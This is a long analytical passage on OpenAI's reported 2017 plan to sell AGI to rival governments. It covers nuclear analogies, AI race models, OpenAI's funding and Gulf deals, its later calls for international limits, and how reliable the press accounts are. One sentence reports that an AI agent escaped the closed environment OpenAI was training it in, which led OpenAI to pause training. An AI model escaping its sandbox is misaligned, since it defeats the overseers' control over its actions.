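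The plan concerned systems far more powerful than anything OpenAI had in 2017. At the time, OpenAI published much of its research, and American export rules largely exempt published research, so the government had little to forbid and nothing worth seizing. Its power over OpenAI would have grown as the product became more valuable. The government can also use its position as a customer to put pressure on a laboratory without seizing anything. To Vima reports that in early 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from doing business with the Pentagon after a fight over the use of AI in war.

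### Did it work for nuclear weapons?

Hedley thought Brockman's reasoning was that the approach had worked for nuclear weapons. The history of those weapons offers some support for a balance between great powers, but almost none for a sale.

The Americans did briefly consider giving up their nuclear monopoly. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a committee under Dean Acheson, with a panel led by David Lilienthal, proposed in March 1946 that an international authority should own the materials and plants needed to make bombs. Their proposal left out enforcement so as not to suggest that Washington distrusted Moscow. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons before introducing checks, and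 refused to give up the veto. Both countries kept working on bombs during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December.

The Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, including the growing hostility of the early Cold War, and historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any version. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. If so, a framework for AI run by a Californian laboratory would have faced the same suspicion in Beijing and Moscow. However, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, so it wasn't foolish of OpenAI's leaders to discuss one.

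The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, but it is an odd precedent for a sale. The nuclear powers built their own bombs, sometimes with help from allies or spies, and then agreed not to hand them out. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office UNODA, bans them from transferring such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". A defender of the plan could say that selling to the customers on Brockman's reported list would not have armed anybody new, since they are the same five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, but Article I bans transfers even among those five.

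The argument about balance is stronger. Hatz reports the view that the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other, because they then shared an interest in keeping everyone else out. Aschenbrenner similarly told Patel that a few great powers and a non-proliferation regime had kept nuclear weapons under control, and that things "could have gone much worse". The world did avoid nuclear war, but luck may deserve some of the credit, because the balance took years to form and the superpowers came close to war more than once in that time.

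It is also unclear whether AGI could be balanced in the same way. Hatz notes that critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general technology with uses throughout the economy, and that it is digital and hard to detect. A government could run a second copy of a program in a secret building, where inspectors couldn't count it as they can count missiles. Even if governments had the same program, they wouldn't necessarily have equal power, since the country with the most computer chips could run more copies.

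### Rivalry and safety

Amodei objected in his December email that the plan would worsen an arms race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple explanation of how that could happen.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a level of capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

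Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. If it cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. Winning when a rival would otherwise have won is worth its safety level times the enmity. Against this, it takes an extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which with *n* equal teams happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains. With μ set at 1, the results are:

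| Teams | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

No team in this model wants a disaster, but each cuts its precautions a little because it expects the others to do so. A real laboratory would do the same by moving money and staff from safety work to faster development. The risk of disaster also rises when the teams know each other's capabilities, from 50% to about 67% for two teams at full enmity. This is a problem for a bidding war, because the seller would have to tell all the governments how advanced its technology was and how close their rivals were to getting it.

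The model describes teams competing to build AI, but the governments in the countries plan would have been buyers. Five customers of one laboratory would start to resemble five racing teams if each secretly improved its own copy, or if countries that lost the auction started crash programmes of their own. Both seem quite likely. Even then, the model's numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend heavily on μ, whose value nobody knows.

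Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing discoveries and building trust, which is close to what Hedley proposed. Their model is about as strong an argument for a joint project of governments as it is against a bidding war between them.

### The case for selling to several powers

The best argument for a balanced sale is that somebody will own AGI, and a single owner might be the most dangerous kind. A government that had it alone could use it against its rivals or its own citizens, and nobody could stop it. Brockman and Sutskever had already written that they feared an "AGI dictatorship". Patel, arguing with Aschenbrenner about a government project, said he would be "concerned about one power getting all the John von Neumanns", using the mathematician as a unit of machine intelligence. By this argument, giving everything to Washington is also a gamble, even if most Americans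 at OpenAI would have preferred it.

Recent work on AI races adds a second argument, that rivals who can't get ahead have less reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in the last stretch before AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. If they race, this stretch takes 18 months. If they all published every finding immediately, it would take 69 months, the same as if they had chosen their pace together. The model is about companies, and its inputs come from an imagined scenario, but the reasoning also applies to five governments that receive the same technology on the same day and share every improvement.

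The governments probably wouldn't share every improvement. Gan points out that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and armies are more secretive than laboratories. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would both suffer from a disaster. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, self-interest alone can lead them to hold back, and racing is no longer a stable outcome. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A balanced sale would therefore have had the best chance among governments that took the danger seriously and let one another see what they were doing, which does not describe the permanent five in 2017 or now.

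Selling to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council is hard to defend on principle. Five governments do not represent all of humanity, and two of them were authoritarian states whose citizens had no say in what their rulers bought. The sale would also conflict with OpenAI's current statement that it does not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals".

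The balanced sale also conflicts with the reason for selling. If Russia refused to pay, OpenAI could supply it anyway, and the other four would wonder why they had paid, or it could leave Russia out and upset the balance that was supposed to justify the sale. OpenAI could make a lot of money only by threatening to leave countries out. A modest, equal fee might have avoided the problem. Split five ways, the $150 million for 2018 comes to $30 million each. Governments pay that kind of money for a shared research centre such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, so OpenAI would not have needed to frighten anyone into paying it.

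## What OpenAI did instead, 2018 to 2026

Nobody has reported that OpenAI ever auctioned its technology to governments. In the first years after 2017, its money came from rich individuals and then from Microsoft. It has also done business with governments and accepted money from an investment company backed by one of them. Some critics think those deals resemble the countries plan.

### From donors to Microsoft

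In notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in its 2026 rebuttal of Musk, Brockman ranked three ways forward. His first choice was a company with an "appropriate control structure", his second was a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", and his third was to quit with Sutskever and do something of their own. Musk wanted to merge the laboratory into Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

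So the founders sought donations. Musk wished them luck but thought they would fail. He told Brockman that he had "worked hard on gates", presumably Bill Gates, who "didn't even stop by office". The founders did better than he expected, and in mid-January 2018 he congratulated them on a successful round. On 31 January Brockman told him that "reputable people" could be convinced that AGI might arrive within ten years. He wrote that these people had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing.

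By then OpenAI had also considered raising $10 billion by selling a crypto token to the public. Kubinec (2026), in *Elon Musk likes Bitcoin*, explains that in an initial coin offering (ICO), a project sells digital tokens to anyone who wants them, and that many such projects in the late 2010s collapsed soon after raising their money. In both an ICO and the countries plan, buyers would have paid in advance for a technology that nobody had built, but token buyers would have lost only their savings if AGI never came.

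Musk and OpenAI disagree about who stopped the proposed ICO. Musk's lawyers claimed in an amended complaint that he had intervened to protect the laboratory's reputation, according to CryptoSlate's *Court filings reveal Elon Musk blocked OpenAI's ICO plans*. He did write on 31 January that an ICO would cause "a massive loss of credibility". But OpenAI maintains that he had agreed to the idea about two weeks earlier, and that its own leaders had soured on it by the time he objected. Brockman replied the same day that Musk's decision "matches the evolution of our own thinking". This supports OpenAI's second claim, although Brockman may have been tactful because he hoped to keep Musk as a donor.

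Musk left in February 2018. At a farewell meeting he encouraged the staff to look for billions of dollars a year, and said he would pursue AI at Tesla because he didn't believe any other organisation could raise that much. Altman was already working on what Brockman called "a fundraising structure that does not rely on a public offering". In March 2019 OpenAI announced the result, a company inside the nonprofit with a cap on what investors could earn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later explained that the cap removed the temptation to "capture value without bound" and to release something catastrophically dangerous in the process. The board could also cancel all the shares if safety required it, whereas a bidding war between governments would have had no such safeguard.

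Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about 20 times what the nonprofit had received in contributions the year before. OpenAI planned to license Microsoft some of the technology it developed on the way to AGI. Kevin Roose's sources say this investment ended the countries plan, but one of the published emails makes that doubtful. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money "for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". The nonprofit's reserves were tiny, so he was presumably counting pledges or investments in the new company. If he was right, OpenAI was already less desperate for money than it had been in 2017 by the time Microsoft invested. Musk was unimpressed, and put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically.

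OpenAI dropped the cap on returns when it reorganised in 2025. It is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, under a nonprofit. In January 2026, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the company at about $130 billion.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, a few months after Amodei's email against the countries plan, OpenAI published a Charter. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a project more likely than not to succeed within two years.

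The Charter's promise is much smaller than the coalition of laboratories that Hedley had proposed. No other laboratory had to promise anything in return. The promise would take effect only when another project was already close to building AGI, whereas a coalition could have coordinated from the start. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether that project was safe enough to help. OpenAI's leaders had distrusted DeepMind in 2017, so it isn't obvious which competitor they had in mind.

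Even so, one laboratory's promise to drop out could do some good. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, reducing the number of fully hostile teams from five to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 75%. The gain would be larger in a real race if the laboratory that dropped out also lent its safety researchers to the leader.

Parts of the Charter would have been hard to reconcile with selling AGI to governments, though it doesn't mention them. OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". That promise seems to rule out an auction with a single winner, but it less clearly rules out a sale to all five permanent members of the Security Council.

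In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles that omits the promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside. This may be too strong, because OpenAI left the Charter on its website, but the new principles are certainly vaguer. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further. This is closer to Hedley's proposal in that it includes governments and international bodies, but Altman doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or promise to stop competing with anyone.

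### Chips, data centres and "democratic AI"

By then OpenAI was already dealing with a foreign government. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a venture to expand the world's supply of AI chips that might cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Altman also discussed it with Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary. The venture never came close to that scale, but OpenAI did receive Emirati money. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined a funding round in October 2024, and in January 2025 it became one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres.

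In May 2025 the company launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres and versions of ChatGPT adapted to their needs. The United Arab Emirates was the first country to join, with a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, built by the Emirati company G42. *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, describing the offer at a conference that month: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." Kwon also said that countries didn't need the Emirates' wealth to take part. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, sounded less sure about how much control countries would have: "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get."

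The site depends on American permission, because its chips come from Nvidia and the United States controls their export to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Because a data centre cannot operate without chips, such approvals give Washington a say at each stage of construction.

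OpenAI presents this dependence as an advantage. In a policy statement on the programme's security, it says it aims to build "a broad international coalition to promote U.S.-built democratic AI", and describes its offer as an alternative to "authoritarian versions of AI". It also says it is in contact with the officials who oversee export controls. Partner countries commit to investing in Stargate in the United States, where OpenAI wants to keep "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure". Emirati money therefore helps maintain the American lead. In 2017, by contrast, Amodei reportedly saw the plan to sell AGI to rival powers as close to treason.

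| | Countries plan, 2017, as reported | OpenAI for Countries, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Major powers, including China and Russia | Partner countries that Washington accepts |
| What OpenAI sells | AGI, rights to it or priority in using it | Help with data centres, and the use of existing models |
| Who can veto a deal | No veto reported, though Washington could have intervened | US export officials, and OpenAI for each new model |
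| Fear of a rival | Buyers fear one another | OpenAI warns of Chinese AI companies |

The difference in what OpenAI sells is larger than it looks in the table. A government that bought AGI outright could have used it however it liked, which was one of Amodei's objections. A partner in OpenAI for Countries uses models that stay under OpenAI's control. OpenAI must approve each person who has access to the models themselves, and it reviews each new model for risk before deployment, since some may be too dangerous for certain sites. These controls leave the partner with much less independence than a buyer would have had in 2017, and they also make the arrangement much less dangerous.

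OpenAI still appeals to fear of a rival. In Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions*, the company warns that Zhipu AI, a state-backed Chinese developer, is courting governments in Asia and Africa and wants to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western companies arrive. The warning seems aimed mainly at Washington, which has to approve the exports. It is much better founded than Altman's talk in 2017 of a Chinese Manhattan Project, because Zhipu exists and has customers.

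But Zhipu's presence also weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. A bidding war needs one seller and several buyers who are afraid of being left out. In 2025 several sellers were competing for each buyer, so a government that disliked OpenAI's terms could ask Zhipu for better ones, and OpenAI could hardly use the fear of being left out to raise its price.

Washington benefited from the same competition in February 2026. Desmarais recounts that during the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over military AI, OpenAI stepped in and signed a deal with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, on 28 February. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in response. The deal is the closest OpenAI has come since 2017 to the "Government project" that Brockman had listed as the last stage of his path. It also reverses the countries plan, because the government had a choice of suppliers.

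Critics group the Gulf deals with the countries plan. The Lawfare Daily podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) treats the "country plan" and Altman's "entanglements in the Gulf" together as national security concerns. Some American China hawks had objected to the Emirati project from the start, also on security grounds. Axios reports a broader complaint that describing AI as a race the United States must win plays down real dangers and encourages companies to release unsafe systems.

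OpenAI argues that countries will build AI infrastructure anyway, and that they had better build it with an American company under American rules. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, called the Emirati investment "hugely beneficial for the United States", and the money promised to American data centres gives his claim some support. OpenAI's phrase "democratic AI" is harder to defend, because the first customer, the United Arab Emirates, is a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI may mean only that a company from a democracy built the system, which would do little to reassure Emirati dissidents.

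The critics are mostly right that OpenAI again sought money abroad and used fear of a rival to justify it. But unlike the 2017 plan, OpenAI for Countries does not offer rival great powers control of AGI, the prospect that most alarmed staff at the time. The United States can also stop a deal it dislikes.

### Asking for limits

While selling to governments, OpenAI has also asked them to restrain the race. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, written by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in 2023, called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and suggested that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Brockman had also used a nuclear comparison in 2017, but it was about selling bombs rather than inspection.

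The proposals became more frequent in 2026. In June Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an international organisation should be able to coordinate action such as "slowing frontier development when needed". They argued that the incentives of commercial and national competition "are hard to escape", as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the same post, OpenAI described its plan to accelerate its own research by building an automated AI researcher, and expected that AI systems might do a significant part of that research by March 2028.

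On 21 September, two days before Altman was due to address the UN Security Council, OpenAI published a more detailed proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It calls for complementary national and international standards, shared measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities without human help, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). OpenAI wants the United States to lead this effort. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, notes that Washington was then tentatively approaching China, including about a possible hotline.

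This resembles Hedley's presentation, as the *Journal* describes it, much more than Brockman's counterproposal. But in 2026 OpenAI would be helping to write rules for its own competitors, whereas in 2017 it was a small nonprofit that could present itself as a neutral broker. Beijing may also be less willing to accept a scheme led by the United States.

Altman spoke to the Security Council on 23 September. Its five permanent members are the same countries that, according to the *Journal*, Brockman had wanted to sell AGI to. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable. He also asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he said (ABC News,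 *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Amodei made a similar appeal by video.

The day before the speeches, Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, even though OpenAI wanted the US government to lead such an effort. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

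On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wrote that every leading laboratory should be willing to forgo superintelligence if building it would mean surrendering human control. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

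OpenAI favours comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Laboratories can easily calculate and compare scores if they all use the same text and none has trained on it. But people are worse at predicting text than even fairly old language models, so perplexity can't directly show how far a system exceeds human ability. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is a more useful test but much harder to express as a number.

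They argue that without shared rules a careful laboratory would fall behind, and they offer their own experience as an example. In September, after an AI agent escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". An agreement would remove that disadvantage, and Brockman is now asking for one, nine years after Clark understood him to want a prisoner's dilemma between nations.

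Most of the agreement's terms are still missing. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. Laboratories could settle some of this among themselves, but according to the post, countries also "have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". A limit that binds OpenAI and Anthropic would do little good if a government decided to exceed it.

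## How the story came out, and how strong the evidence is

The story first became public as hearsay in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired earlier that year, gave an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. Al-Sibai quotes him describing a plan "to fund and sell AGI by starting a bidding war" between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. Aschenbrenner was surprised that OpenAI's leaders had been willing to sell to Beijing and Moscow, and he found something "eerily familiar" about playing governments off against each other by warning that China would go ahead if one held back.

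Aschenbrenner named nobody and dated the plan only to "several years ago". He joined OpenAI long after 2017, so everything he knew about the plan came from the "multiple people" who had told him. He also had a grievance. He believed he had lost his job for worrying about China, so he would readily believe that his bosses had once planned to sell to it. By his account, he had written a memo warning that the Chinese Communist Party might steal OpenAI's "key algorithmic secrets", and the human resources department called it "racist" and "unconstructive". The company then questioned his loyalty, searched his computer and fired him for leaking, because he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers.

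OpenAI told Business Insider that it shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with how he described its work. The statement doesn't mention a bidding war. Futurism, Al-Sibai's outlet, asked OpenAI specifically about the bidding war, but her article doesn't include a reply.

The interview is weak evidence of what happened in 2017, but good evidence that people who knew OpenAI were telling the story by early 2024. That was nearly two years before the company's quarrel with Anthropic over Pentagon work became front-page news, so it is unlikely anyone made up the story for that quarrel.

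### The Wall Street Journal, March 2026

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin placed the story in the autumn of 2017, after a presentation by an adviser they don't name, and attributed the idea to Greg Brockman. Hagey knows the subject well, and The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* identifies her as Altman's biographer. But the plan takes up only four short paragraphs of a long article about the feud between two companies.

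Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, according to the text To Vima republished. They don't say how many people they interviewed, and they don't attribute the episode to any particular person. Elsewhere in the article they cite documents, such as an email Altman sent to the board in November 2019 and a memo Dario Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. They cite none for the plan, so this part presumably rests on people's memories of a conversation more than eight years old. The article includes no reply about the plan from Brockman or OpenAI.

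The passage includes a question Amodei asked, the answer he got and what he privately thought of it. Only Amodei or someone he confided in could have supplied his private reaction. But the answer, that Brockman chose the nuclear powers so as not to destabilise the world, is the most favourable thing anyone has reported about Brockman's motives, and people who want to damage an enemy don't usually pass on his excuse. This makes the passage more believable, because it suggests that either someone on Amodei's side was being fair or the reporters also heard about the exchange from someone closer to Brockman. They do report Brockman's view of other arguments with Amodei.

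### The New Yorker, April 2026

On 6 April *The New Yorker* published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The article is 16,000 words long, according to the description of Klonick and colleagues' Lawfare episode about it, and the investigation took 18 months, according to StationLM. Generative AI Newsletter's *The New Yorker just dropped a bomb on Sam Altman* lists its main materials as more than 100 interviews, unpublished memos by Ilya Sutskever and private notes that Amodei kept for years.

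Those figures describe an investigation of Altman's whole career, and only a small part of it concerns the countries plan, so they don't mean that more than 100 people confirmed the plan. The passages that other outlets quote rely on Page Hedley, Jack Clark, an unnamed junior researcher, several other unnamed people involved, and documents.

Still, this was much stronger evidence than the earlier accounts, because two people who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 spoke on the record. Hedley is the best witness because he gave the presentation that set off the discussion and describes how executives answered his objections. Clark, as policy director, would have been expected to know about any plan involving governments, but his quoted remarks don't show whether he heard Brockman make the proposal or learned of it afterwards.

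The documents could be stronger evidence than either man's account because they don't rely on later memories. Farrow and Marantz cite them, along with several people involved, for the claim that executives grew more excited about the idea. The passages reproduced by other outlets don't describe the documents, and how much they prove depends on what they are. Slides by Brockman, or messages in which he discussed prices, would nearly settle how serious he was, while a note by an opponent of the plan would show only how seriously that opponent took it.

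Sutskever's memos are unlikely to be the documents in question, because he wrote them for the board in 2023, when it was considering whether to fire Altman. Amodei's notes are a more plausible candidate. However, 龙 writes that in the two years after the plan, Amodei began recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him, so the notes are a little less likely to cover the plan itself.

Some later writers have not clearly separated the documents from the interviews. The Substack writer ope1, in *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, attributes the line "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" to "contemporaneous records", which would make it strong evidence of how Brockman argued. Landymore's attribution to Hedley is more specific and probably right.

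Farrow and Marantz put the story to the people it concerns. They obtained a denial from OpenAI, and on Offline, Marantz described Brockman's position. The Lawfare description praises the article for telling its story "with receipts", but the reporters have not shown anyone else their evidence for the countries plan.

### The Atlantic, September 2026

*The Atlantic* published Kevin Roose's article on 29 September. Roose is a technology columnist for *The New York Times* and co-host of the podcast Hard Fork, according to his publisher's note on NetGalley. 量子位 reports that he had interviewed more than 150 people for a book, *The AGI Chronicles*, and obtained internal emails and chat records. The article draws on that research and appeared while he was promoting the book. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* followed two days later.

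Roose is the only reporter whose number of sources for the plan itself is public, and he had five. His account also added Sutskever as a second author of the plan, the argument that governments would take AGI from private companies anyway, and a different explanation of why OpenAI lost interest. His most important discovery was the email Amodei sent to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives in December 2017.

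The email is the best piece of evidence for the plan. Amodei was criticising colleagues who had supposedly come up with the idea, and he wrote to them directly, three years before he left to start a rival company. Inventing the proposal or exaggerating it beyond recognition, as someone might when complaining to a newspaper, would have been pointless because the recipients knew what they had said. So by December 2017 there must have been something that Amodei could call a plan and that they would recognise.

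It is less clear that the email proves an intention to sell. All the harms Amodei warned of could plausibly follow from a sale of AGI to Russia and China. But he might also have raised his objections about atrocities and moral legitimacy to a joint research project with those governments, which is closer to what OpenAI admits it considered. His warning about an arms race fits a sale better, because countries that share a project have less reason to race each other.

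Amodei also wrote that the plan would intensify the arms race "rather than" reduce it. This may mean its supporters had claimed it would make the race safer, as Brockman did in the *Journal*'s account.

Amodei's strong language should be discounted somewhat. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei often declared his own position the morally right one, which made it hard to disagree. The colleague was recalling the period around 2020, but if Amodei already argued this way in 2017, "atrocities" may reflect his style as much as the content of the plan.

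### What supports each claim

| Claim | Who reports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders discussed a deal with several governments | All four accounts, and OpenAI in milder terms | First-hand from Hedley, second-hand from Aschenbrenner, and Amodei's email |
| Brockman proposed it | The *Journal*, *The New Yorker* and *The Atlantic*, which adds Sutskever | Recollections of named and unnamed people |
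| The buyers would have included China and Russia | All four accounts | Second-hand from Aschenbrenner, unnamed sources in the *Journal* and *The Atlantic*, and Hedley's remark about Putin |
| Executives grew more excited about it | *The New Yorker* | First-hand from several people involved, and documents from the time |
| Executives raised it with a potential donor | *The New Yorker* | Source unclear |
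| Amodei objected in writing | *The Atlantic* | Document |
| OpenAI dropped it because employees talked of quitting | *The New Yorker*, while the *Journal* has Amodei considering it | Recollections of former employees, with Altman's motive inferred by Hedley |
| OpenAI dropped it when Microsoft invested | *The Atlantic* | Source unclear |

The claims with the broadest support are the ones OpenAI disputes least. The accounts of the executives' growing excitement and the conversation with a donor come only from *The New Yorker*. The claim about the excitement is fairly strong because the magazine has documents to support it. The claim about the donor is weaker, since nobody has explained how Farrow and Marantz know about the conversation.

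Even the evidence for China and Russia as buyers is a little weaker than the number of sources makes it look. Hedley's question about Putin doesn't list the customers. Aschenbrenner is the only source recorded naming the three governments himself, and he wasn't there.

### How many independent witnesses?

At most a few dozen people at such a small laboratory could have known about the plan at first hand, so the four accounts may not be independent. Every reporter could have heard about the same five minutes of alarm on Hedley's part, each through different people.

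Suppose five people remember a sale, and each has a 20% chance of having misunderstood a discussion about cooperation. If they formed their impressions independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. If four of them only know what the fifth told them, the chance is 20%. The percentages are invented, but it matters who told whom because five accounts are much weaker evidence if they all come from one person.

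Amodei is the most obvious link between the accounts. The *Journal* reports his private thoughts, *The New Yorker* had his notes and *The Atlantic* includes his email. He may not have given any of this to reporters himself. Friends or colleagues could have done so, and the executives who received the email could have kept copies. Hedley, whom Amodei had hired, is a second link, because both the *Journal* and *The New Yorker* begin the story with his presentation. Hedley, Clark and Amodei are quite possibly among Roose's five sources.

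The reporters could also have influenced one another. If Farrow and Marantz's 18 months ran up to publication, they started in about October 2024, a few months after Aschenbrenner's interview. They may well have heard it and asked former employees about a "bidding war", which could have suggested the phrase to them. *The New Yorker*'s wording is very similar to Aschenbrenner's, including the idea of playing the powers against each other. The similarity may also be because he had heard the story from the same people, or because the description is accurate.

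There are two good reasons to think the reports are at least partly independent. The *Journal* and *The New Yorker* published within a few weeks of each other, when Farrow and Marantz must have finished most of their work, so neither article is likely to be based on the other. The reports also differ in ways that copying would not explain, but that different people's memories of different meetings could. Only the *Journal* reports the idea of limiting sales to the nuclear powers to keep the world stable, and only *The Atlantic* includes the argument about governments seizing AGI.

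But differences between the accounts can also be a reason for doubt. If Sutskever helped devise the plan, it is odd that neither earlier report mentions his part, at least in the passages other outlets quote. He may have joined Brockman later, or Roose's sources may have assumed that the two men agreed because they ran the laboratory together.

### What the witnesses have at stake

Amodei and Clark have the largest financial interest. Both are among the seven co-founders of Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* reports that the first day's trading valued the company at about $1.27 trillion and each co-founder's holding at more than $20 billion. When the spring articles appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a story in which OpenAI considered selling AGI to Vladimir Putin suited Anthropic very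 well.

Amodei also has personal reasons to think badly of Brockman. After 2017 he fought to keep Brockman off OpenAI's language-model project, and when Altman asked him to stay in 2020, he said he could not work with Brockman. By then Brockman had written a harsh review of Amodei's sister Daniela, accusing her of abusing her power. In early 2026 Amodei was comparing the court battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. Anything he said about Brockman by that point would need corroboration. But most of these fights came after the email, which is another reason to trust it more than later recollections.

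According to 龙, Anthropic's founders and OpenAI signed an agreement not to disparage each other when the founders left, which may also have affected what people were willing to say in public. If the agreement still applied in 2026, it would help explain why Amodei's opinions of the plan come from an old email and from people who seem to know what he thinks. Clark did speak on the record, but he described how the proposal would have worked without giving an opinion of the man who made it.

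Hedley has no known stake in a rival laboratory, but he is not neutral. He has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and in April 2025 he signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. He is also the hero of this story, in which he proposes cooperation and his superiors turn it into a sales pitch, and that could colour his memory. But he may have joined the campaign partly because of what he saw in 2017, in which case his opposition to OpenAI is a result of the episode and no reason to doubt it.

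The unnamed witnesses are difficult to assess. Unlike Farrow and Marantz, readers don't know whether the junior researcher who thought the plan "insane" now works for OpenAI, Anthropic or neither.

OpenAI and Brockman have at least as much reason to downplay the plan as their critics have to exaggerate it. OpenAI now works for the Pentagon, and Brockman has given $25 million to a political group that supports Donald Trump. Admitting to having seriously considered selling AGI to China and Russia, even nine years ago, would embarrass either of them. OpenAI had nothing to gain from admitting that it briefly considered becoming an international project, so that admission is more informative than its denials.

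Sutskever could help more than almost anyone else. He received Amodei's email and later turned against Altman, so he has less reason than Brockman to protect the company. He is now a competitor, though, and if Roose is right about his role, he has his own reputation to protect. None of the press accounts quotes him on the plan.

### The court papers and the missing documents

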